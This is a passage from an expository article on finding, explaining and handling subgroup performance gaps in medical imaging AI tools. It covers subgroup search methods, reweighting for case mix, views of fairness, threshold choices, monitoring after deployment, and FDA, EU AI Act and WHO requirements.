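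AFISP first ranks patients by how large the model's error tends to be for people with their characteristics. It then finds the largest share of patients, starting with those with the highest expected error, for whom the AUC falls below a chosen limit. Here the limit was 0.944, the AUC of a simpler model, and the share was 10%. Finally, a rule-learning program looks for combinations of up to three characteristics that distinguish these patients from the rest.

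The search produced 13 groups. In the worst, 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, the AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.986 overall. Unlike DOMINO's clusters, these groups have descriptions that a doctor can apply to new patients. An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations of one or two characteristics returned 748 groups, including all 13, but many of the 748 contained largely the same patients. In a simulation with one planted group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%. AFISP is much faster, though, when there are thousands of variables.

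These gaps may partly reflect differences in patient mix. Easy comparisons between very sick patients and fairly well ones raise the overall AUC, and a group of people who all have serious lung disease has fewer of these. The significance tests also look too optimistic. One group's confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the limit of 0.944, yet its P value was below 0.0001. The test may have treated 100 bootstrap resamples as 100 independent measurements. All the data came from one hospital network, so nobody has checked the groups elsewhere.

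In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) divided 30,510 heart-attack patients into three separate sets, using 20% to fit models that predicted death, 60% to search for groups with performance gaps and 20% to check the findings. Their method repeatedly splits patients on whichever variable best separates those whose risk the model overestimates from those whose risk it underestimates. In simulations with no real gaps, it reported a group about 5% of the time, as intended. In the heart-attack data, many of the patterns it found held in the final 20%, particularly in groups of at least 50 patients.

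### Which search to use

The simplest search is to have an expert look through the errors, as the radiologist did with the missed pneumothorax cases. The expert should also see correctly classified images from patients with the same diagnosis. If 60% of the missed cases contain a pacemaker, for example, pacemakers may be just as common in the detected cases.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used clustering to study a model for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and compared the groups on which the model performed worst and best. Among people without atelectasis, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the labelled images in the worst group and 10% in the best. Among people with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the labelled images in the worst group and 99% in the best. The model did badly on people with cables but no atelectasis and people with atelectasis but no cables, as one would expect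 if it treated cables as a sign of disease.

Researchers can also estimate a missing attribute from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, trained software to predict attributes such as image quality and adjusted its probabilities using a small labelled set. Wrong predictions mix the groups, which can make a gap look smaller. Suppose sensitivity is 90% on tabletop photographs and 70% on handheld ones, and a fifth of the photographs in each predicted group belong in the other. The measured sensitivities would then be 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

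| Approach | When it is worth doing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of errors | As a first step for almost any imaging tool | The expert may overlook rare or subtle patterns |
| Search of recorded variables | With thousands of patients and dozens of reliable fields | It can't find a cause that no field records |
| Clustering of images | With thousands of images, few useful fields and someone to inspect the groups | Groups may mainly reflect the model's predictions |
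| Estimating a missing attribute | When the evaluator already suspects an attribute and can label a sample | Wrong guesses hide part of the gap |

Expert review is usually the best choice for a study with a few hundred images, because clusters would contain too few diseased patients to measure the model's performance. With a larger set, an evaluator who uses clustering should also split the patients by the model's prediction alone. A discovered group is interesting only if the model performs worse on it than expected from that split.

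### Confirming a group on new patients

The worst group in any search looks bad partly by chance. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% for everyone, and a search divides the patients into 15 groups with 50 diseased patients each. The lowest of the 15 sensitivities will be about 70% on average. In new patients from that same group, the sensitivity would return to about 80%.

Holding back images for DOMINO's final step prevents the clustering from fitting to the model's errors on those images, but the evaluator still picks the worst group after seeing the held-out results. Sutariya and Petersen warn against testing a group for significance after choosing it this way. The pacemaker experiment used the same 200 annotated images to help identify pacemakers as a feature of A10 and later to score the retrained model. Confirming the findings requires data from patients whose images were not used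 in either step.

Someone must also describe each failing group in words, and people often get this wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of everyday photographs on which a model did badly and asked them to describe each failing group. They then tested each description on a new sample of photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these than on photographs of the same kind of object in general. With groups from DOMINO, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 35% when the students saw a random selection of errors.

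Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group seemed to have an obvious theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, only 60% were correct, about the same as for all groups found by an algorithm. This is probably because such algorithms tend to select images that the model gets wrong. If a model fails on a few snowy scenes, the group may contain mainly those, and a viewer will conclude that snow is the problem although the model handles most snowy scenes well. Three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. Clinicians looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

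To confirm the suspicion about pacemakers, an evaluator would fix the definition, "a pacemaker is visible on the X-ray", and collect new X-rays from people with and without one. Someone who can't see the model's output would label the pacemakers, so that its predictions play no part in deciding who belongs to the group. An independent reference standard would determine who has an enlarged heart. If the model treats pacemakers as a sign of disease, its specificity should be lower in people who have one. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a specificity of 90% from 80% would take about 200 people with normal hearts in each group.

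## Working out why a gap exists and whether it is unfair

Suppose data from new patients confirm that a retinal tool misses more disease on handheld photographs than on tabletop ones. The evaluator has to find the cause before anyone decides how to respond. Training the photographers won't help if the camera can't capture small lesions. The gap might also exist only because clinics with handhelds see patients at an earlier stage of disease, in which case a better camera won't help.

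### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reference standard | Specialists regrade a sample from both groups without knowing which is which, or patients have a more definitive test | The gap shrinks with the new grades |
| Different case mix | Reweight the groups to the same severity, or use both devices on the same patients | The gap shrinks |
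| A threshold that does not transfer | Compare AUCs, then choose a threshold on some of the group's patients and test it on others | The AUCs are similar and the new threshold closes the gap |
| Poor technique | A novice and an expert scan the same patients with the same device | The tool does worse only on the novice's images |
| Information lost by the device | Skilled operators use both devices on the same patients, and experts read the images | The experts also do worse on the cheap device's images |
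| Too little training data for the group | Retrain the model with more of the group's cases and test it on new patients | Experts read the images well, and the model improves as cases are added |

Several of these causes can contribute to the same gap. The reference standard is the best place to start, because most of the other checks rely on it. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of a low-quality scanner whose images make lesions harder to see, so graders may miss some. The paper also simulated wrong labels in one group of mammograms and found that the group's results depended on whether the data used to set the threshold contained the wrong labels, so a labelling problem can look like a threshold problem.

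*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared how often radiologists disagreed about chest X-rays from different patient groups. Disagreement was generally low and similar across groups, with a larger difference only by age, so the paper concludes that label errors were probably not a major cause of the model's performance gaps. But measuring disagreement can't reveal errors that all the radiologists share.

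Wrong labels for one group do the most damage when a model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an experiment that relabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy before training. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images revealed little about group membership, as with sex in retinal photographs, because the model mostly recovered by learning from the correctly labelled group. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, so a model can learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group. Devices often leave obvious traces in their images too, so wrong labels on images from one clinic's scanner could harm mainly that clinic's patients.

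Lotfinia and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on thresholds. Within each of two hospitals, none of their 117 chest X-ray models had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. When they pooled data from several hospitals, the AUC differences became significant in 40 models, so an apparent AUC gap between racial groups may partly be a difference between hospitals.

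Case mix includes how staff took the image. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, sensitivity for an enlarged heart was 59% when the X-ray beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart's outline. The model could seem to work worse for a group with more front-to-back X-rays even if it worked equally well for everyone X-rayed in the same way.

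#### When experts do worse too

In *Two Handheld Retinograph Devices Evaluated by Ophthalmologists and an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (2024), Romero-Aroca, Fontoba-Poveda and colleagues photographed 2,130 patients in Spain with three cameras. Retina specialists and an AI read the photographs. The reference was the specialists' reading of the photographs from the hospital's standard camera.

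| | Standard camera | Aurora handheld | Smartphone camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs the specialists could not grade | 0.9% | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| Photographs the AI could not grade | 0.9% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| Patients in whom the specialists found mild retinopathy | 110 | 109 | 93 |
| Photographs in which the AI found mild retinopathy | 220 | 218 | 146 |
| Patients in whom the specialists found severe retinopathy | 18 | 18 | 18 |
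| Photographs in which the AI found severe retinopathy | 36 | 36 | 36 |

With the smartphone, the specialists found 93 of the 110 patients with mild retinopathy (85%), so its photographs had probably lost information that no retraining could restore. The AI found mild retinopathy in 146 of 220 photographs (66%). Its published sensitivity is higher, at 83%, apparently because that figure leaves out photographs the AI couldn't read. The AI may therefore have lost more sensitivity than the specialists did, and retraining might recover some of that loss. But the specialists' figure counts patients and the AI's counts photographs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

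Romero-Aroca and colleagues suggest that the smartphone's problems may come from difficulty focusing it or from its pixel count. Difficulty focusing is the more convincing explanation, because the smartphone had 28.4 megapixels and the other two cameras had 5. If focusing was the problem, better technique might have helped. When experts do worse on a device's images, the model isn't the whole problem, but the cause could be either the camera or the person holding it.

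Engineers can test an ultrasound device without patients by scanning a phantom, a test object with a known structure. *Handheld Ultrasound*, an international consensus document, describes a phantom test of 19 handheld devices that compared how deep the beam reached with how wide it was. For heart imaging, every handheld scored below the worst of 142 cart-based systems. For small structures near the skin, many handheld and cart-based scores overlapped. According to the document, such scores don't necessarily predict whether an image is good enough for a particular diagnosis.

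#### When the model may be at fault

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model on images from a $1,350 handheld probe and found it about seven times less accurate than on hospital images. Retraining with up to 27 handheld images did not detectably improve the model, and retraining with only two made it worse. A test with so few images can't show whether several hundred would help.

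Software can also create part of a device gap. The model takes wide images, but the handheld produced tall ones, and simply resizing them to fit squashed the fetal head by a factor of about 2.3. An evaluator who resized them this way would have measured a device gap about three times as large. It's therefore worth checking the exact image that reaches the model before blaming the probe.

### Why an ideal model can still perform unequally

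Pfohl and colleagues consider the best possible predictor, which calculates each patient's exact probability of disease given the available information. Suppose half the patients in group A have a 5% risk and half have a 95% risk. In group B, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. The disease is equally common in both groups. If a tool using this predictor flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, it will flag 95% of the diseased patients in group A but only 60% in group B.

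Group B's patients are harder to tell apart with the information available, so the model performs worse for them even though it has no fault to repair. These patients need a more informative test.

Equal performance isn't necessarily fair either. A cruder tool might detect 60% of diseased patients in both groups. For every 100 diseased patients in group A, it would miss 35 more than the ideal predictor, and it would find no more in group B.

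Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ:

| Kind of difference | What it means | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients' characteristics differ, but the same characteristics carry the same risk | One clinic's patients have had diabetes for longer, but two people with the same duration and blood sugar have the same risk of retinopathy at either clinic |
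| Outcome shift | The same characteristics carry different risks | Two groups have the same ages and blood pressures, but one has worse access to treatment, which nobody recorded, and has more strokes |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | More patients in one group have an enlarged heart, but enlarged hearts look alike on everyone's X-rays |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Doctors diagnose one group later, so its X-rays show more advanced disease |

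In the chest X-ray data used in *From Detection to Mitigation*, 18.3% of black patients and 11.5% of white patients had an enlarged heart. This difference would be a pure label shift only if the condition looked the same in both groups. The late-diagnosis example comes from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024).

The right way to compare groups depends on the type of shift between them. If the model doesn't use group membership, sensitivity and specificity will be equal across groups under a pure label shift, so a gap in either needs another explanation. For the same kind of model, matching the groups on the relevant characteristics removes the gap under a covariate shift. Under an outcome or presentation shift, matching on characteristics alone or on disease alone generally isn't enough. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

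Jones and Glocker argue that data alone can't show why a gap exists or whether it is unfair, because opposite causal explanations can fit the same dataset. Anyone who measures bias has to assume how the data arose and decide which causes are unfair. In one of their examples, inconsistent referral policies lead patients in different places to have ultrasound scans at different stages of disease. The model may work as well as it can on late-stage scans, but the policy that delayed those scans may still be unfair.

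### Reweighting two groups to the same case mix

Suppose 100 diseased patients had tabletop photographs and another 100 had handheld ones. A separate clinical examination established how severe their disease was.

| | Severe disease | Moderate disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 57 of 60 found (95%) | 32 of 40 found (80%) | 89 of 100 (89%) |
| Handheld | 19 of 20 found (95%) | 56 of 80 found (70%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

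The gap is 14 points, but the handheld group has twice as many moderate cases, which are harder to detect. To give the tabletop group the same mix, the evaluator counts each severe tabletop case as 20 ÷ 60, or one third of a patient, and each moderate case as 80 ÷ 40, or two patients. The tool then finds 57 × ⅓ + 32 × 2 = 83 of 100. Case mix accounts for 6 of the 14 points, and the other 8 remain:

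total gap = (89% − 83%) from different patients + (83% − 75%) from worse performance on similar patients

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same kind of split to explain why a model's performance changes between two settings.

The result depends on whose case mix the evaluator chooses. Giving the handheld group the tabletop group's mix raises its sensitivity to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, which leaves a gap of only 4 points. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the handheld in this example is worse only for moderate disease, so the gap is wider where moderate disease is more common. A clinic should use the mix it expects to see.

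With these figures, the method of Pfohl and colleagues described earlier would leave a gap of less than 3 points, because it reweights the whole test set, including the handheld patients.

The separate examination is essential because blurred handheld images could make severe disease look moderate to graders who judged severity from the photographs. Reweighting would then make a gap caused by the camera look like a difference between patients.

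### When patients are missing from the data

Reweighting can't correct for patients who never entered the data. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the healthy people in each group, but 50% of the diseased people in one group and 25% in the other. Something similar could happen if diseased people in one district often went to a distant hospital before anyone recorded a diagnosis.

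Suppose each group contains 1,000 people whose X-rays look alike, and 200 of them have the disease. With those percentages, the data would look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Diseased people in the data | 100 | 50 |
| Healthy people in the data | 640 | 640 |
| Risk according to the data | 13.5% | 7.2% |

A model that can distinguish the groups will learn the two wrong risks. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, they will treat group A but not group B, even though both are equally likely to be ill. A calibration test on the same data would show no error in either group, because the same patients are missing from the test data.

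Plain comparisons of sensitivity can also mislead when milder cases are less likely to come to the clinic. In the handheld group above, suppose all 20 severe cases came but only 20 of the 80 moderate ones did. The tool would find 19 severe and 14 moderate cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be 33 ÷ 40, or 82.5%, when the true figure for all 100 cases is 75%. Weights could correct this only if the evaluator knew how many moderate cases had stayed away, and if those who came were typical of the rest.

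*CIPHER* (2026) points out that when group and disease both affect which patients are selected, failures concentrate in particular combinations of the two, such as one form of a disease in one vulnerable group. The missing patients may be the ones the tool works worst for.

### Three views of what fairness requires

#### Equal performance

On this view, a patient's chance of a missed diagnosis shouldn't depend on skin colour, income or address. A health service owes everyone equal concern, and if it uses a tool that regularly fails one group, it treats that group's members as less important. Unequal accuracy can also directly harm patients when groups compete for care. If a tool finds 90% of cases in the city and 75% in the countryside, city patients will take a larger share of the specialist appointments that both groups need.

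In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) generally oppose strict equality, but they make a practical argument for temporarily withholding good performance from a developer's most profitable customers, since this gives the developer a reason to fix the tool for everyone else.

The main objection to equalising performance is that it can be done by making the tool worse for some people, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a tool for predicting lung cancer that has lower sensitivity for black patients. Its developers first reclassify black patients with uncertain predictions as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still narrow the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. The tool then misses more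 cancers in white patients, and no black patient benefits.

This can happen unintentionally. Many methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule, and changing uncertain decisions in both groups is often the way to satisfy the rule with the least loss of accuracy. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data, results for the better-off group got worse in both.

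Defenders of equality reply that few of them value it above everything else. They can regard the levelled-down tool as better in one respect but worse overall, because it harms patients for no benefit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which prevents levelling down. This reply works, but anyone who makes it accepts that equal performance isn't enough to make a tool fair.

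#### The best attainable performance for each group

A patient with cancer needs a correct diagnosis and gains nothing when the tool misses another patient's cancer. Each group should therefore get the most accurate predictions possible, even if some groups' diseases are harder to detect. An ideal predictor would meet this standard, which never requires anyone to accept a worse tool just to match another group.

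The weakness of this view is that it depends on what counts as "attainable". A developer who never collected handheld photographs could call 75% the best attainable sensitivity, although another thousand photographs might raise it to 85%. The view is convincing only if the developer has to show what more data, better training or a different device would achieve, and at what cost.

#### A minimum standard for every group

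A missed cancer is just as harmful when the tool misses cancers at the same rate in every group. Supporters of a minimum standard therefore ask whether the tool is good enough for each group, and accept differences above the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who favour this approach, would require a minimum sensitivity in every group, for example, and would allow worse performance in one group only if it was necessary to improve performance in another.

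Raising sensitivity to meet the minimum with the same model usually means more false alarms. Someone also has to decide where to set the minimum, and if it is low, a large gap could still count as acceptable. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule requiring the same share of each group to be above a minimum can still lead to levelling down, because lowering the share in every group would satisfy it.

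### A less accurate device or none at all

Suppose a city screens for retinopathy using a tabletop camera, with a sensitivity of 90%. A rural district can afford only a handheld camera, with a sensitivity of 75%, and has no other screening. The health service's minimum sensitivity is 80%.

| Decision | Cases found per 100 in the city | Cases found per 100 in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the handheld | 90 | 0 |
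| Use the handheld | 90 | 75 |
| Use the handheld and make the city's tool equally insensitive | 75 | 75 |

People who want each group to have the best attainable performance would use the handheld, if 75% is the best the district can get. A strict minimum rules it out. Supporters of equality could disagree. If they compare only the tools' sensitivity, using the handheld creates a gap of 15 points. If they compare how many people in each place get a diagnosis through screening, it narrows the gap from 90 points to 15.

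The risk that a false all-clear could stop people from seeking help is a poor reason to refuse the handheld, though it is the best argument for doing so. Suppose that without screening, 20 of the district's 100 diseased people would see a specialist because of their symptoms. Even if everyone the handheld missed then stayed at home, screening would still find 75. False reassurance would be a good reason to refuse a device that found fewer than 20. Accepting 75% also risks removing the pressure to buy a better camera, as supporters of a minimum can argue, but that risk justifies a deadline for replacing the handheld more than it justifies leaving the district without screening.

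The answer also depends on whether the programme needs to find severe or mild retinopathy. The Spanish specialists found all 18 patients with severe retinopathy on the smartphone photographs, a sensitivity with a 95% interval of 82% to 100%. For mild retinopathy, the interval was 77% to 90%. If the programme required a sensitivity of at least 80%, the smartphone would pass for severe disease, but the result for mild disease would be inconclusive. A district that used the smartphone would still need a plan for the roughly three in ten photographs that nobody could grade.

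## Acting on a gap and reporting it

A health service that accepts a weaker device for now, as the rural district might, can still try to get better results from it. The right response depends on what causes the gap.

| Response | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new threshold for the device or group | The tool ranks the group's patients well, but their scores run higher or lower | More false alarms or more missed cases, and several thresholds to maintain |
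| An image-quality check that asks the user to repeat the scan | Poor images that a second attempt usually fixes | Longer visits, and some patients still get no result |
| More user training | Novices get poor images from a device that experts use well | Staff time, spent again whenever trained staff leave |
| Retraining on the missing data | Experts can read the group's images but the model can't | New data, then new tests in every group |
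| Sending the group to a specialist or for another test | The image doesn't contain the information | Appointments, travel and patients who never arrive |
| Narrowing the intended use | The tool works for others, and this group has a better alternative | The group loses the tool, or staff use it anyway |
| Not deploying | The tool fails in its main intended use or does worse than current care | Patients lose any benefit it would have brought |

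If errors in the reference standard caused the gap, the evaluator should correct the standard and leave the tool alone.

Suppose novices with handheld cameras photograph 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy. The tool finds 75 of the 100 and raises 90 false alarms. A lower threshold might raise sensitivity from 75% to 85% and reduce specificity from 90% to 80%. The clinic would then find 10 more patients with retinopathy and send 90 more people without it to a specialist.

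A quality check could be cheaper. Suppose a fifth of the photographs are poor, and sensitivity is 35% on those and 85% on the rest, which gives the same 75% overall. If the software asks for a repeat and three quarters of the poor photographs become good ones, sensitivity rises to about 82%. The clinic has to take 200 repeat photographs. If it also refers the 50 people whose photographs are still poor, it finds about 86 of the 100 cases.

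The check can also make a tool look better than it is if the images it rejects are the difficult ones. In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends counting the rejected images and recalculating performance as if the model had got them all wrong.

Retraining may not close a gap. It brought only a small gain for patients with pacemakers in the chest X-ray study, and no detectable gain with 27 handheld images of the fetal head. Retraining also produces a new model, which may do worse for a group that the old one handled well.

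In tuberculosis screening, another route to diagnosis works better than a new threshold for people who have had the disease before, because old scars raise their scores. Chen and colleagues cite a study of two programs that had about 60% specificity in people without previous tuberculosis and 22–24% in people with it, at sensitivities near 90%. At those rates, about 770 of every 1,000 previously treated people who are now well would need a laboratory test, compared with 400 of every 1,000 well people who never had the disease. A higher threshold would spare many of them the test but miss some whose tuberculosis had returned. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with earlier ones instead.

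The other group is people with HIV, whose X-rays may show little sign of tuberculosis. In a clinic in Mozambique for people with advanced HIV, qXR flagged 58 of 116 patients with a recorded diagnosis of tuberculosis. Laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of the diagnoses, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy, but it is a good reason not to treat a low score as ruling out tuberculosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a rapid molecular test and a urine test for people with HIV who have symptoms, screen positive or are seriously ill. Chen and colleagues argue that a low AI score should never delay those tests.

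Narrowing the intended use is sometimes the only safe choice. The FDA notes in its draft that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that subgroup, and that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. A warning in the manual does little for a novice who has only one camera. But excluding novices with handheld cameras would remove 60% of the hypothetical retinal tool's expected use. If nothing else raises the tool's performance for that group to the required standard, and the clinic has a better way to find the disease, the tool isn't ready for its intended use.

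### Thresholds that depend on sex or race

A shared threshold misses more patients in a group whose scores tend to be lower. Separate thresholds can correct this without new data or equipment.

But a programme first has to decide what it wants to make equal. In Nzimande and colleagues' data, equal sensitivity would require a much lower threshold for women than for men. Sung and colleagues instead set thresholds at which 2% of people would test positive. When they set thresholds by sex alone, the result was 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women, because tuberculosis was rarer in women. The two studies used different software, but the two goals would conflict for any group in which the disease is rarer and scores are lower. A programme short of tests has a reason to choose the second goal, but women with tuberculosis could reasonably object that the higher threshold would miss more of them.

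A threshold based on race is harder to defend. Suppose device B halves every score, and 80% of black patients but only 20% of white patients attend clinics that use it. An evaluator who compares scores by race will find that black patients' scores are lower. Halving the threshold for black patients would fix the problem for the 80% on device B, but it would flag too many of the 20% on device A. It would also still flag too few white patients on device B. Halving the threshold for device B instead would fix the problem for everyone.

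Race may also stand in for late diagnosis, other illnesses or missing laboratory tests, and a threshold based on race would treat every patient in a group as if those differences applied to them. It is usually better to look for the cause and record that. In one retrospective analysis that Chen and colleagues cite, adding age, sex, HIV status and previous tuberculosis to the AI score raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity. Nobody has yet tested that model with a fixed threshold on new patients. Chen and colleagues recommend always checking results by sex, but don't consider a gap enough reason to set separate thresholds.

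A programme that adopts them should confirm the benefit on new patients and publish how many cases each group gains or loses, because the average gain in Uganda hid a loss for older women.

### Monitoring after deployment

A group's results can get worse even if nobody changes the tool, for example when trained staff leave, a clinic buys another camera, or patients start to come at an earlier stage of disease. In its draft, the FDA lists changes in patients, input data and users among the things a maker should watch. It also warns that users are less likely to notice a decline when the process is highly automated.

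The groups to track are the primary groups in the protocol, the main intended-use combination, and any group that has its own threshold or a known gap. Tracking each site and device model also makes sense, since a fault often starts at one site or in one model. For every patient, the clinic can record whether the image was usable, how many attempts it took, whether the tool flagged the patient, and whether the patient completed the follow-up.

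Combined figures can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose novices and experts see equal numbers of patients. If the share of patients flagged falls from 15% to 9% for novices and rises from 15% to 21% for experts, the clinic's overall share stays at 15%. Some changes are also just random variation. With 300 patients a month and a true rate of 15%, the monthly figure will fall between about 11% and 19% in 19 months out of 20, so the clinic should decide in advance how large a change will trigger an investigation.

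The clinic can't tell from these counts how many diseased people the tool clears. To find out, it has to give the reference test to a random sample of cleared patients. Suppose 10% of patients have retinopathy and specificity is 90%. Among 400 cleared patients, about 5 would have retinopathy if sensitivity were 90%, and about 12 if it were 75%. In community tuberculosis screening, where perhaps one cleared person in a thousand has the disease, a sample of 400 would probably contain no cases. A programme there needs a much larger sample or has to combine several rounds.

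For programmes with little money, Chen and colleagues propose a minimum of version records, referral counts, occasional random testing and agreed triggers for action. Nobody has tested this package as a whole. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in Vietnam where agreement between human readers and the software changed over time while training and referral were also changing, so a shift in the figures isn't always caused by the model.

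#### After a software update

An update can change the scores enough to make the old threshold useless, as happened with Lunit and CAD4TB. It can also affect devices unequally, so the evaluator has to recheck the threshold in every primary group. Nzimande and colleagues note that no straightforward procedure exists for finding new thresholds when a program changes partway through a study.

The safest method is to run both versions on the same images for a while and act only on the old version's results. The evaluator compares the share of each group that each version flags, and arranges reference tests for a sample that includes people both versions cleared. The programme then sets the new threshold, checks that the laboratory can handle the referrals, and keeps the old version available in case the new one fails.

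American hospitals can't assume that a regulator has reviewed each update. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a maker can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each one. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

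### A results table for every evaluation

The main results table should have a row for each primary group and one for the main intended-use combination. The example below uses figures published by Nzimande and colleagues. It is for a hypothetical programme that uses version 7 of CAD4TB with the overall threshold of 22 and plans to screen mainly people with HIV on the portable Delft Light system.

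| Group | People | With tuberculosis | Unusable X-rays | Sensitivity at 22 (95% interval) | Specificity at 22 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,524 | 288 | Not given | 90% (86–93%) | About 65% (64–66%) |
| Delft Light, portable | 678 | 69 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | Below 70% (not given) |
| Fujifilm | 542 | 65 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | At least 70% (not given) |
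| Innomed 1 | 1,890 | 48 | Not given | Below 90% (not given) | At least 70% (not given) |
| Innomed 2 | 2,525 | 89 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | Below 70% (not given) |
| Sedecal | 889 | 17 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | Below 70% (not given) |
| Men | 3,330 | 191 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | Below 70% (not given) |
| Women | 3,194 | 97 | Not given | Below 90% (not given) | At least 70% (not given) |
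| People with HIV | 1,795 | 122 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | Below 70% (not given) |
| People with previous tuberculosis | 1,148 | 58 | Not given | At least 90% (not given) | Below 70% (not given) |
| **People with HIV on the Delft Light** | **Not given** | **At most 69** | **Not given** | **Not given** | **Not given** |

"Not given" means the figure is missing from the study's main tables. The limits of 90% and 70% follow from the thresholds each group needed to reach them. For example, women needed a threshold of 7 for 90% sensitivity, so at 22 their sensitivity must be below 90%. The two intervals in the first row are Wilson intervals calculated from the totals. They are somewhat too narrow for new patients because the threshold of 22 came from the same data.

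Nzimande and colleagues wanted to compare thresholds, and their tables do that, but a programme manager needs the bottom row, which can't be calculated from the other rows. The unusable X-rays matter too. The study left out 1,236 people from the Lesotho survey because their X-rays were unavailable, but the main tables don't show which system had taken those images or how many others were unreadable.

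The 2022 ultrasound study by Gomes and colleagues came closer. It reported sensitivity and specificity for the baby's position by device and by operator, but it too had no row for novices using handheld devices.

Notes to the table should give the software version, how and when the investigators chose the threshold, what counts as a novice, how they scored unusable images, and how many other groups they examined. In its draft, the FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. If users can choose between several thresholds, the agency also wants the label to give subgroup results for each one, where applicable.

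### What regulators and the WHO ask for

In the United States, the main document on these questions is still a draft. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains only recommendations, and the agency has marked it "not for implementation". The document was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but in April 2026 MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre, planned to issue a final version. Taylor reported that it is now a top priority.

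The draft comes closest to requiring separate results for low-cost devices and novice users. Its list of subgroups includes equipment and user skill but not equipment price, so a maker could report results by camera brand without showing that the worst-performing camera was also the cheapest.

Monitoring is mostly voluntary. When the FDA clears a device because it is similar to one already on the market, the agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan. It can require one as a condition of authorising new types of device and those with the highest risk.

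The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main rules don't yet apply to medical devices. Article 10 requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups of those people "when appropriate". Article 15 requires the maker to declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. A maker could comply with all three articles without publishing separate results for novices or cheap devices.

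An amending regulation published in July 2026 delayed these rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the Act's sections on high-risk systems, which include all three articles. The law firm Cooley says the rules will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that standards and support are in place first.

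The same regulation could further weaken the rules for medical devices. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where product-specific laws already contain similar requirements for AI. The regulation could also make subgroup testing easier, because it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

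The WHO's advice on tuberculosis software is more practical. Since 2021, it has conditionally recommended the software for reading chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, based on evidence it rates as low-certainty. Chen and colleagues report that the recommendation includes local calibration of the threshold and continued monitoring. In 2025, the WHO said that six products met its performance standards, but it has not set a single threshold for all programmes. Nzimande and colleagues report that its toolkit advises programmes to find a suitable threshold through local research before they start screening. This is the right advice for a new device or clinic, though the programme has to pay for the laboratory tests this requires.

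### What the reporting checklists add

Journals and researchers also have checklists. Chen and colleagues recommend STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and single out its emphasis on intended use, the source of the data, the reference standard, uncertainty, subgroup performance and how people work with the AI. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models and calls for performance to be reported with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups such as social and demographic ones. STANDING Together, a set of recommendations about health datasets, recommends that developers decide in advance which groups may be at risk of harm, then report how the tool performs in each.

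Researchers who follow this advice can still leave out users' level of experience and device price if they don't think these define key subgroups. Both plainly do when a tool is meant for novices with cheap devices.

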